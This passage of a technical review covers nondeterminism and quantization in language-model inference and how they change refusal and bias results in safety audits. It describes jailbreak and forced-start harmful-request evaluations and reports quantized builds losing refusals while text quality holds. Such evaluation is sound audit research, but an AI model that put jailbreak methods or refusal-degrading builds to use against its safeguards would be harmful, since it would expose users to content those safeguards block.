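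Sampled decoding is affected too. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions in batches of 2 to 16 prompts on a single chip and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. This is roughly as expected, because a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is $0.25\delta$ when $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01\delta$ when $p = 0.99$. The variation was similar for all four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Fu and colleagues therefore suspect that some models seem less stable than others mainly because they give intermediate probabilities more often or produce longer replies.

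### How much do accuracy and length change?

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al.) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The weights, prompts and greedy decoding stayed the same. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups for one reasoning model and one ordinary chat model.

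| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Reply length, bf16 | Reply length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points | 2,774 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | AIME'24 | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
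| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | MATH500 | 0.83 points | 0 | 53 tokens | 0 |

The 9-point difference on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about five problems. The text of its MATH500 replies changed far more than the score did, with more than 90 per cent diverging somewhere in bf16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. A refusal rate over several hundred prompts might be about as stable as the MATH500 score, although Yuan and colleagues did not measure refusals.

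They also argue that low precision makes averages over sampled replies less reproducible, but their evidence is weaker here. When the reasoning model answered each AIME problem 16 times, its average score varied across set-ups by 1.7 points in bf16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers per problem, the score varied more in FP32 (0.7 points) than in bf16 (0.4). Random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 answers and 1.1 with 64, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the variation comes from rounding.

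### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that outputs don't usually vary because a GPU's parallel threads finish in a different order each time, though people often blame this. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says that in a typical pass through a language model "there is usually not a single atomic add present". An atomic add here means that threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some kernels do work this way, and their results can vary. When Cooper and colleagues let every thread add its partial sum as soon as it was ready, 50 runs on the same GPU gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 tests.

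According to Thinking Machines, the same weights can give different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. A kernel may split each sum into many pieces to keep the chip busy when there are only a few requests, but not split the sums at all when there are many. The same prompt can then get a different answer depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Servers that use CPUs have this problem too.

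A batch-invariant kernel splits each sum the same way however many requests are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists matrix multiplication, attention and normalization among the operations that needed such kernels, and describes adding them to SGLang, a serving program like vLLM. NVIDIA's standard matrix library does not guarantee batch invariance. Cooper and colleagues ran one request through it at twelve batch sizes, and at eleven the output bits differed from those produced when the request ran alone.

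Deterministic kernels are slower. In one test, a task that took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM took 42 with the deterministic kernels, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent for the matrix multiplications alone. They also describe LLM-42, which reduces the slowdown by generating text with fast kernels, checking it from time to time against a replay in a fixed order, and going back if the tokens differ. With this approach, only requests that need determinism are slowed down.

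Batch-invariant kernels make output repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types, because another type may round differently inside its multiplication circuits. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *EigenAI*. Their company sells AI output that outsiders can check by running the request again and comparing the bytes, and every request specifies the GPU type, driver version and software container. Someone checking the output on a different type of GPU would have to allow small numerical differences within some error bound.

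### Matching results on different GPUs

Most of the difficulty comes from tensor cores, the circuits that make matrix multiplication fast on NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't document exactly how they round, and the rounding changes between generations. In each of nine tests by Cooper and colleagues, tensor cores gave identical bits on the A100 and L40S but different bits on the H100.

LayerCast, a partial remedy proposed by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication, which takes 34 per cent less memory than keeping everything in FP32. This makes the rounding differences tiny, but the order of addition can still vary from chip to chip. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also computes in FP32, but it fixes the order of every sum in the linear layers, where most of the computation takes place. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary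 arithmetic units, which follow a published standard to the last bit.

They compared both methods with ordinary bf16, using three models, four benchmarks and three types of GPU.

| | Ordinary bf16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a different reply on at least one GPU type | 31 to 100% | 0 to 0.51% | 0 to 0.08% |
| Median change in decision margin between GPUs | 0.063 | 0.00002 to 0.00004 | 0 between A100 and L40S; 0.000008 against H100 |

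LayerCast can't eliminate token switches. The share of tokens at risk is proportional to the size of the differences, so making the differences ten times smaller only makes switches ten times rarer. ReproFuse's 0.08 per cent came from a single maths problem, in which two tokens tied exactly on the H100 but one led by 0.0000038 on the other two GPUs. Cooper and colleagues traced this to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

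ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is slow. Even in a mode that accepts FP32 inputs, tensor cores did the same multiplications 2.4 times as fast while generating text and 5.6 times as fast while reading the prompt. Operators also have to give up autotuning, in which the software tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. This search selected the same version on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single A100 changed the selected version for one of the nine, so restarting a server could change its output.

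Some apparent hardware differences are actually caused by changes in the prompt. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when a comparison ran past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6 per cent of replies diverge.

A deterministic set-up also can't reproduce an audit already run on ordinary kernels. ReproFuse gives the same results on different chips, but its FP32 arithmetic produces different logits from those the auditor recorded in bf16, so the auditor would have to use ReproFuse from the start.

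### Exact sums with integers

Computers add integers exactly as long as the total fits, so the order makes no difference. This makes INT8 models a useful test case. The earlier comparison of the CUTLASS and Triton kernels belongs to a pair of studies by one researcher, which began with Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*. In these checkpoints, no product of a weight and an activation can exceed 128 × 127 = 16,256 in size. A sum of $K$ products therefore fits into a 32-bit integer if

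$$16{,}256 \times K < 2^{31}$$

which holds for any $K$ up to 132,104. The longest sum in the models had 12,288 terms. The kernel next converts the total to FP32, which is exact up to $2^{24}$, and the largest total that Chen observed was 2,374,517. Up to this point, two correct kernels must have exactly the same number.

The kernels can still differ in the final scaling and rounding. One may compute $(\text{total} \times s_a) \times s_w$ and the other $\text{total} \times (s_a \times s_w)$. Suppose a calculator keeps two significant digits, the total is 19, and the scales are 1.4 and 1.6. Multiplying from the left gives 26.6, rounded to 27, and then 43.2, rounded to 43. Multiplying the scales first gives 2.24, rounded to 2.2, and then 41.8, rounded to 42.

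When Chen fed both kernels identical inputs, about five output numbers in a million differed, none by more than one bf16 step. With floating-point FP8, the share of differing numbers rose from 8 to 53 per cent as the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms.

Yet even a difference of five in a million was enough to make all 64 of Qwen3-1.7B's 256-token continuations differ between the two kernels. In a smaller test, each kernel repeated its own output exactly after a restart. Chen also had the model score the same fixed text with both kernels to find where they differed. The top-ranked token differed at 4.7 per cent of all positions, and at 34 per cent of positions in the tenth with the smallest decision margins. It never differed where the margin was above about 9.

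Chen found a larger effect without changing the kernel. When a model scored a finished text in one pass, it chose a different token at 8.6 per cent of positions than it had when writing the text token by token. An auditor who scores prepared replies in one pass, which is quicker, is therefore measuring something slightly different from what a user sees.

The exactness of integer sums depends on the hardware. Chen notes that some older Intel processors add INT8 products in pairs through a 16-bit intermediate that can overflow, so the argument for exactness doesn't automatically apply to them. But Chen also cites Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, who found byte-identical integer sums across different code paths on ARM processors.

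Operators can't always choose the kernel. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), also by Chen, reports that vLLM has no CUTLASS kernel for INT8 on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. An INT8 model fails there on its first pass unless the operator disables CUTLASS, in which case vLLM uses Triton instead. If the host in the running example served an INT8 build and moved to Blackwell, the move would also change the kernel.

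### Power-of-two scales

Multiplying by a power of two, like the doubling of weights described earlier, causes no rounding. If all the weight scales are powers of two, both orders of multiplication give the same bits, except for numbers at the edge of the format's range. Chen first tested this by replacing every weight scale in the checkpoint with the nearest power of two. The two kernels then produced identical text, but the change badly damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose by 157 per cent.

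The sequel found that the method was the cause. In the four-weight example from the first section, the scale was 0.1, and the weights 0.42 and −0.70 became the integers 4 and −7. The nearest power of two to 0.1 is 0.125. Changing only the scale turns these weights into 0.5 and −0.875, which are 25 per cent larger in magnitude than the values the file represented before. Dividing the original weights by the new scale and rounding again gives the integers 3 and −6, which represent 0.375 and −0.75. Chen did this for whole models, after checking that the same procedure with the old scales rebuilt the existing INT8 file.

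| Model | Identical replies, ordinary scales | Identical replies, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

Each reply was 64 tokens long. The changes in perplexity for the two smaller models could be noise, but the 90 per cent interval for the largest model's change excludes zero and reaches +0.76 per cent. Chen measured speed only for the smallest model. Prompt processing ranged from 9.6 per cent slower to 1.4 per cent faster, on a machine that was also doing other work.

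This is a small sacrifice for identical text, but the new file's weights differ from those in the old INT8 file. An operator who adopts power-of-two scales after an audit therefore replaces one kind of variant with another. The guarantee also covers only the linear layers. When Chen tried the first, damaged version in SGLang, only one of eight replies matched vLLM's, presumably because the two programs also differ in attention and other steps.

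### Faults that a tolerance can't catch

When exact equality is impractical, an engineer might accept a new kernel if its outputs stay within one bf16 step of the old kernel's. Chen tested this rule by deliberately putting faults into a reference version of the INT8 layers. Five of the faults affected the final scaling and rounding: rounding the scales to bf16 too early, rounding an extra time between the two multiplications, multiplying the scales together first, truncating instead of rounding to the nearest value, and folding one scale into the sum.

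The one-step tolerance caught none of the five faults. Chen's full set of checks caught only the truncation of digits, and only because a separate check required exact equality under power-of-two scales. It missed the other four even when they affected every number in a layer. *The Integer Alibi* had presented these checks as a way to decide whether two kernels are interchangeable, and Chen has now retracted that claim.

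No tolerance can separate these faults from legitimate differences between correct kernels, because both move an output by at most one step and bf16 has no values in between. A tolerance of one step accepts both, and a tolerance of zero rejects correct kernels in 188 of 196 layers. One of the "faults", multiplying the scales together first, is itself a legitimate way to write a kernel.

Power-of-two scales remove the legitimate differences, so any remaining difference must be a fault, at least within the range where the argument holds. Rounding the scales early or rounding between the multiplications no longer changes the result.

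Counting how many outputs differ might reveal faults that measuring the size of the differences misses. A kernel that always cuts off surplus digits should change about half of its outputs, whereas two correct kernels differ on about five in a million. Its errors are also all toward zero, so they could build up from layer to layer in a way that ordinary rounding errors don't. Chen's checks did not count the differences, and the experiment did not measure how the faults affect the text.

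All of this INT8 evidence comes from one author, who tested one model family and one pair of kernels on one consumer GPU, an RTX 4090. Chen looked for a second suitable pair in ten serving programs and found none. The code was still private when both papers appeared in August 2026, so nobody else could easily repeat the work. The arithmetic behind power-of-two scales is easy to check by hand, but the perplexity increases need replication on other models.

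### Does determinism hide what a model might do?

One objection to forced determinism is that it makes a model look more predictable than it is. In the earlier example, where "Sorry" and "Sure" were nearly tied, a deterministic run with greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, while sampling would produce "Sure" almost half the time.

But that problem comes from greedy decoding, and deterministic arithmetic works just as well with sampling. The program's random number generator starts from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. An auditor can run each prompt with a thousand different seeds to see the range of replies, and still replay any of them exactly. Alves and colleagues describe requests that include a seed and the decoding settings for this purpose.

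Using the same random seed does not guarantee the same output unless the arithmetic is also fixed. Suppose a program picks "Sorry" when the random number is below that token's probability, and "Sure" otherwise. If the random number is 0.500, the program picks "Sorry" when the token's probability is 0.507, but "Sure" if a small rounding change lowers that probability to 0.498.

Letting the arithmetic vary between runs is also a poor way to explore a model's behaviour, because rounding noise changes the output of greedy decoding only where two tokens are nearly tied. If a model, when sampled, would start a harmful reply one time in ten and refuse otherwise, the refusal's logit is about 2.2 higher. An auditor relying on rounding noise would almost never see the harmful reply, but sampling with a hundred different seeds would produce it about ten times.

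## How much does ordinary quantization change behaviour?

On standard benchmarks, a carefully quantized model scores about as well as the original. In October 2024, Red Hat, which publishes quantized models, reported on more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1 at three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. It compared each 16-bit original with an INT8 build, an FP8 build and a build with 4-bit weights.

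All the quantized builds kept over 99 per cent of the original's average score on an older collection of benchmarks, and at least 96 per cent on a harder one. On coding problems, the 8-bit builds kept 99.9 per cent and the 4-bit builds 98.9 per cent. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by largely the same team, which found FP8 "effectively lossless".

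Red Hat made these builds itself and tuned them on the older collection, so the harder collection is the fairer test. It attributes part of quantized models' bad reputation to poor tuning, and its results show what careful tuning can achieve. Someone who quantizes a model with a single command may get worse results. Red Hat also didn't test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

Newer results also show little change on some safety tests. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits and in four quantized builds, the smallest with about 1.1 bits per weight. Every quantized build refused about 98 per cent of plainly harmful requests and about 33 per cent of harmless ones that sounded alarming. On ambiguous multiple-choice questions, every build avoided the stereotyped answer about 97 per cent of the time. The general knowledge score fell only in the smallest build,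 from 95.2 to 87.7 per cent.

### The same score from different answers

As in the earlier example of two models with equal refusal rates, an unchanged average can hide changed answers. If a share $g$ of prompts start to show some behaviour after quantization, and a share $l$ stop showing it, then

$$\text{shift} = g - l, \qquad \text{churn} = g + l$$

According to Kaya's summary of *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta and colleagues, 2024), quantizing a model flips individual answers while accuracy stays flat.

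Accuracy alone puts only loose limits on churn. Rababah and colleagues give the example of two versions that each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly. The share of questions that both answer correctly could range from 20 to 60 per cent, so churn could range from 0 to 80 per cent.

Their own measurements are harder to use. They report a "decision flip rate" of 31.8 per cent for a 6-bit build of Mistral-7B on science questions, but this figure includes questions that both versions got wrong. The original scored 80.8 per cent and the build 71.0, and both were right on 68.2 per cent, so the churn is actually

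$$80.8 + 71.0 - 2 \times 68.2 = 15.4 \text{ per cent}$$

Even that may be too high, because the original models' scores in the same study probably come from a different set-up than the quantized models' scores. Rounding to 4 bits should do far more damage than rounding to 8, but the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rises by 25 per cent between the original and the 8-bit build and by only another 3 to 6 per cent between 8 bits and 4, depending on the 4-bit format.

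Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) provide better evidence in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized each of ten chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways and compared the results with the originals on about 85,000 questions from 13 bias benchmarks. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, 13 to 14 per cent of answers changed even where the average bias score showed no significant change. The figure was 21 per cent in a set of multi-turn conversations, but there an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, classified replies as biased or unbiased. Hua and colleagues checked this judge on other open-ended benchmarks and found that, on two of them, only about half of the changes it reported were real.

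Most of the changes were to answers the original model was unsure about. Quantization flipped 10 to 20 per cent of the most uncertain answers, but usually less than 2 per cent of the most confident ones. This fits the previous section's account of decision margins. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped, although that training may have changed other things too.

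Precision mattered more than model size. At 8 bits, about 2 per cent of the average bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Changes toward more bias were about as common as changes toward less.

Averages can also hide opposite changes for different groups of people. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points while those about men rose by 7. Hua and colleagues also mention changes from −14 to +18.6 points "within the same model", but their detailed results show that the two extremes come from different models. These extremes are also the largest changes among a great many comparisons, so chance probably explains part of them.

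Churn on its own is weak evidence of harm, because sampling alone often changes a model's replies. Kaya sampled two replies to each harmful request from the same 16-bit weights. One reply was harmful and the other was not for 15 per cent of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 19 per cent with Llama-3.2-3B. When one of the two replies came from a 4-bit build instead, the figures were 18 and 19 per cent. Most of that churn would therefore have occurred without quantization. For an audit, it matters more whether the changes tend in one direction or are concentrated in one group or topic.

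### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya tested whether quantization tends to make models more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. The study compares quantized builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals on the same prompts.

In the "forced start" test, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it must continue. In the "free start" test, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise or reframe a request to get past the model's refusal training, and it writes the reply from the beginning. Another language model then judges whether the reply complied with the prompt.

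Kaya also made an 8-bit build of each model as a control, because rounding to 8 bits hardly affects how well these models predict text. In the table, a positive shift means more compliance.

| Model | 8-bit shift, forced start | 8-bit churn, forced start | 4-bit shift, forced start | 4-bit churn, forced start | 4-bit shift, free start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 points | 9.6% | **+6.2 points** | 18.0% | −2.3 points |
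| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 points | 10.1% | 0.0 points | 18.5% | **−10.3 points** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 points | 3.0% | −1.6 points | 8.0% | +3.8 points |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The 8-bit builds produced different text for most prompts and changed the judge's verdict on up to a tenth of them, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

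With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0 per cent of requests at 16 bits and 24.2 per cent at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit build complied on 68 prompts, and only the original on 33. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction on the jailbreak prompts, complying with 45.0 per cent at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. Its response changed from compliance to refusal on 54 prompts and from refusal to compliance on 13. The 8-bit build showed no significant change on the same prompts.

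The direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is better established than its size. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies without knowing which build had written them, and the shift measured from these labels was 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge often missed replies that had started to comply when the 128-token limit cut them off. The human check was important because the judge was also a Qwen2.5 model and ran at 4 bits, but the check relied on one person and covered only the forced start.

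Llama-3.2-3B's shift seems to come from a greater tendency to refuse jailbreak-style prompts, rather than from better recognition of harm. The 4-bit build refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5 per cent before quantization. It refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before.

The choice of prompts also helps to explain why Ferrara found refusals so stable. When Kaya gave the models plain harmful requests with no forced start, the three 16-bit originals complied with 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of them, and no 4-bit build differed from its original by more than 2.7 points. Few such requests come close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance more than doubled, from 1.6 to 4.3 per cent. An auditor who uses only prompts that the model nearly always refuses can miss a shift that shows up on prompts it refuses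 less reliably.

Small samples can also exaggerate the effect of quantization. In an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, and the result looked highly significant. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points. Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank, from −14.5 points to −10.3, but remained clear.

### The size of the error or its pattern?

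A 4-bit build is the original model plus a small rounding error in nearly every weight. Errors of this size might push a given model's behaviour in the same direction whatever their exact values, or the direction might depend on which weights happened to round up and which down.

To find out, Kaya made 16-bit models with artificial errors. One version reversed the sign of every rounding error. Others halved or doubled the errors, shuffled them among neighbouring weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows how much each version changed compliance, in percentage points.

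| Errors added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real errors with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real errors shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

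The size of the errors alone does not explain their effect. Six shuffled and random versions of the same size averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. Larger doses of the real errors produced larger shifts, and reversing the errors reversed the sign of the estimate.

This is roughly what would happen if every weight's error nudged the compliance rate slightly up or down and the nudges added up:

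$$r(W + aE) \approx r(W) + a\sum_i s_i E_i$$

Here $r$ is the compliance rate, $a$ is the dose, and $s_i$ is the sensitivity of the rate to weight $i$. Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum. Shuffling keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights, so the sum can be positive or negative.

The formula is only an approximation. For Llama-3.2-3B, it predicts that reversing the errors would raise compliance by 10.3 points, but Kaya measured 3.7. The part of the original shift that changes sign with the errors is −7.0 points, half the difference between the two measured shifts. The remaining −3.3 points, their average, could reflect a general tendency of this model to refuse more when its weights are disturbed. On average, the three shuffled versions also lowered compliance, by 4.8 points.

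The experiment also doesn't show that rounding errors are worse than other errors of the same size. One random version moved Llama-3.2-3B by 6.5 points and one shuffled version moved it by 7.3. If the rounding errors were a seventh draw from the same distribution, they would have the largest effect about one time in seven. Kaya ran the full set of controls only in the two cases that had already shown a shift. The rounding errors may have happened to do more damage to the weights that matter for refusal.

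In either case, the loss in text prediction is a poor guide to the change in compliance. MXFP4 made all three models worse at predicting text than any other format in the main comparison did. Yet it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by only 0.7 points, while Llama-3.2-3B's free-start compliance fell by 16.0 points. The half-strength errors hardly affected Llama-3.2-3B's text prediction, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, but still lowered its compliance by 5.8 points.

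A build can also fail in ways that a refusal test doesn't measure. In 10.5 per cent of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B continued past the end of its answer and generated the user's next message. No other build that Kaya tested did this. The fault remained when Kaya converted the weights back to 16 bits, so the rounded weights caused it, not the kernel.

### Large refusal losses with good text quality

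*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports far larger changes. The study covers six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 45 quantized builds of them. In nine of these builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points, while a standard quality score improved or fell by less than 2 points. A developer who checked only text quality would approve these nine builds.

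| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
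| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2-bit) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The sizes of these changes depend on how one counts refusals. Kadadekar used both text patterns and a language-model judge, and the two methods differed by 65 points for one build. The largest change the judge found in any build was 57 points, not 68. Labels from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the first judge's in 90 per cent of cases and didn't remove any build from the list. But no human checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes.

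A more serious doubt is that differences in the builds or software, rather than rounding, may explain some of the changes. There is no obvious reason why rounding would improve a model's text by 8 points, as it apparently did for two builds of Llama-3.2-1B. The AWQ and GPTQ builds also came from different tools than the GGUF builds, which Kadadekar ran with llama.cpp. If the programs wrapped the prompts in different templates, for example, that alone could change both text quality and refusals. Running the same 16-bit weights in both programs would test this. Kaya ran such a test with llama.cpp and mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers, and found no significant difference in the results.

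Some of the builds may also be faulty, like the GPTQ build that Kaya excluded. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost text quality along with refusals. But a faulty build can still reach users, especially if its text reads well, so Kadadekar's central warning that good text quality is no reason to skip the safety tests still holds. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that AWQ and GPTQ usually destroy refusal.

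Neither study found a reliable warning sign inside the model that could replace a full safety test. Kadadekar compared the internal direction that mediates refusal before and after quantization, and found that it had hardly changed in any of the builds, including the dangerous ones. Kaya measured how far each build's internal state moved along this direction. The 4-bit errors moved it as predicted in both models, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged.

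Kadadekar built a score from the wording of refusals, such as how often they start with the same phrase. It flagged all nine builds and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar chose the features and cut-off using those same 45 builds, so the score may do worse on others. It also requires collecting the model's replies to harmful requests, which is most of the work of testing refusals directly.

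### Comparing the two studies by format

Much of the apparent disagreement between Kaya and Kadadekar about 4-bit quantization disappears when their results are compared format by format. The table gives the shifts in compliance that Kaya found and the largest change in refusals, in either direction, according to Kadadekar's judge.

| Format | Kaya | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | No significant shift | Up to 2.6 points |
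| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | No significant shift in two models | Up to 2.7 points in six models |
| mlx-lm default, 4-bit | +6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B; −10.3 for Llama-3.2-3B | Not tested |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 for Qwen2.5-3B; no significant shift for Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 57 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −5.2 for Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 51 points |
| llama.cpp, 2 and 3 bits | Not tested | Up to 16 points |

Both studies found 8-bit builds and Q4_K_M stable. It isn't clear why Q4_K_M is stable. The format uses about 5 bits per weight, but an mlx-lm build with the same number of bits shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M also changed the verdict on 11.5 and 15.8 per cent of prompts in Kaya's two tests, so it doesn't preserve the original's individual answers unusually well. A moderate shift remains possible for Llama-3.2-3B, where Kaya's interval reaches +6.0 points, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M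 builds after further checks.

Results for AWQ and GPTQ still conflict, even though both studies tested these methods on Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's two builds refused over 20 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build moved in the opposite direction from Kadadekar's, complying with fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and software, and made their builds with different tools, so these results alone can't show which difference caused the conflict. The name of a method is therefore not enough to predict how a build will behave.

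Other audits had similar results. According to Kaya, Kharinaev and colleagues examined 66 quantized variants in a 2025 study and found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Most of the tests so far involve a refusal or a choice among fixed answers. Ferrara argues that quantization does most of its damage in longer answers to open questions. Ferrara's benchmark has 320 prompts in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, that give a model the opportunity to express a stereotype without asking for one. In one prompt, a user who runs workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city.

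The stereotype rates in Ferrara's *QuantiBias* for three quantized builds of Qwen3.6-27B are not enough to support its conclusion that quantization makes models more biased. The 4-bit build expresses a stereotype in 23.8 per cent of its answers, the 2-bit build in 26.7 per cent and the 1-bit build in 26.6 per cent. Measuring the effect of quantization also requires the same judge's rate for the 16-bit original. If that rate were also about a quarter, quantization would have changed it little, if at all. Ferrara writes that the gap between open-ended answers and standard tests exists "at every precision", which hints at this possibility.

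The three figures are also too close to show that stronger quantization makes matters worse. If each is based on 320 answers, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 3.4 points, more than the largest gap between any two.

Scores did increase with a different judge, Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model under test, which scored the same answers at 4.2, 5.3 and 7.8 per cent. But the independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged three to six times as many stereotypes in the same text, and its scores showed almost no trend after the 2-bit build. In a smaller comparison of five model families, all the changes between 8 bits and 2 bits were within the margin of error under both judges. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional.

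The paper also lists eight cases where the 1-bit build's output asserted a stereotype and the 4-bit build's output did not. One stereotype is that women on average have more developed emotional intelligence. Ferrara picked the most severe examples from cases where the smaller build did worse, so they show that individual answers changed but aren't evidence of an overall shift. A search for cases where the 4-bit build did worse might have produced a similar list.

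Ferrara does establish that a model can pass the usual safety tests and still express stereotypes in a quarter of its open-ended answers. This matters for audits of models at any numerical precision. Asking the model to reason before answering roughly halved the rate for Qwen but made no difference for Gemma, the other main model in the study.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, repeats the argument for a policy audience and concedes that a rise with compression is "the less certain claim". Ferrara also wrongly claims that labels such as "4-bit" understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. The measurements in *QuantiBias* show that the labels overstate compression for most builds. The "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B, for example, uses 5.2 bits per weight.

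### FP8 and the largest models

Many providers serve large models in FP8, but there is much less evidence about how this format affects safety. Red Hat's FP8 results cover accuracy and text similarity. Kaya, Kadadekar, and Hua and colleagues all tested formats that round only the weights, whereas FP8 serving usually rounds the activations too.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests whether language models use knowledge of later events when they analyse old economic data. The model sees economic figures for a past month, with or without the date, and makes predictions. Jia measures how much more pessimistic the model becomes about crisis months, relative to calm ones, when it is shown the date. The table shows this effect for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at three precisions.

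| Precision | Effect of revealing the date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (Jia's reference) | +19.3 points | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +17.2 points | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| bf16 | +5.6 points | −2.3 to 13.4 |

An auditor who tested this model in bf16 might have concluded that it had no such problem, while users of the FP8 version got a model that did. If rounding caused the difference, we would expect the 4-bit build to be at least as far from bf16 as the FP8 build is, but it is slightly closer. FP8 and bf16 differ by about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Two other measures stayed stable across all three precisions. Jia calls the result boundary evidence, partly because the two bf16 runs differed a good deal from each other.

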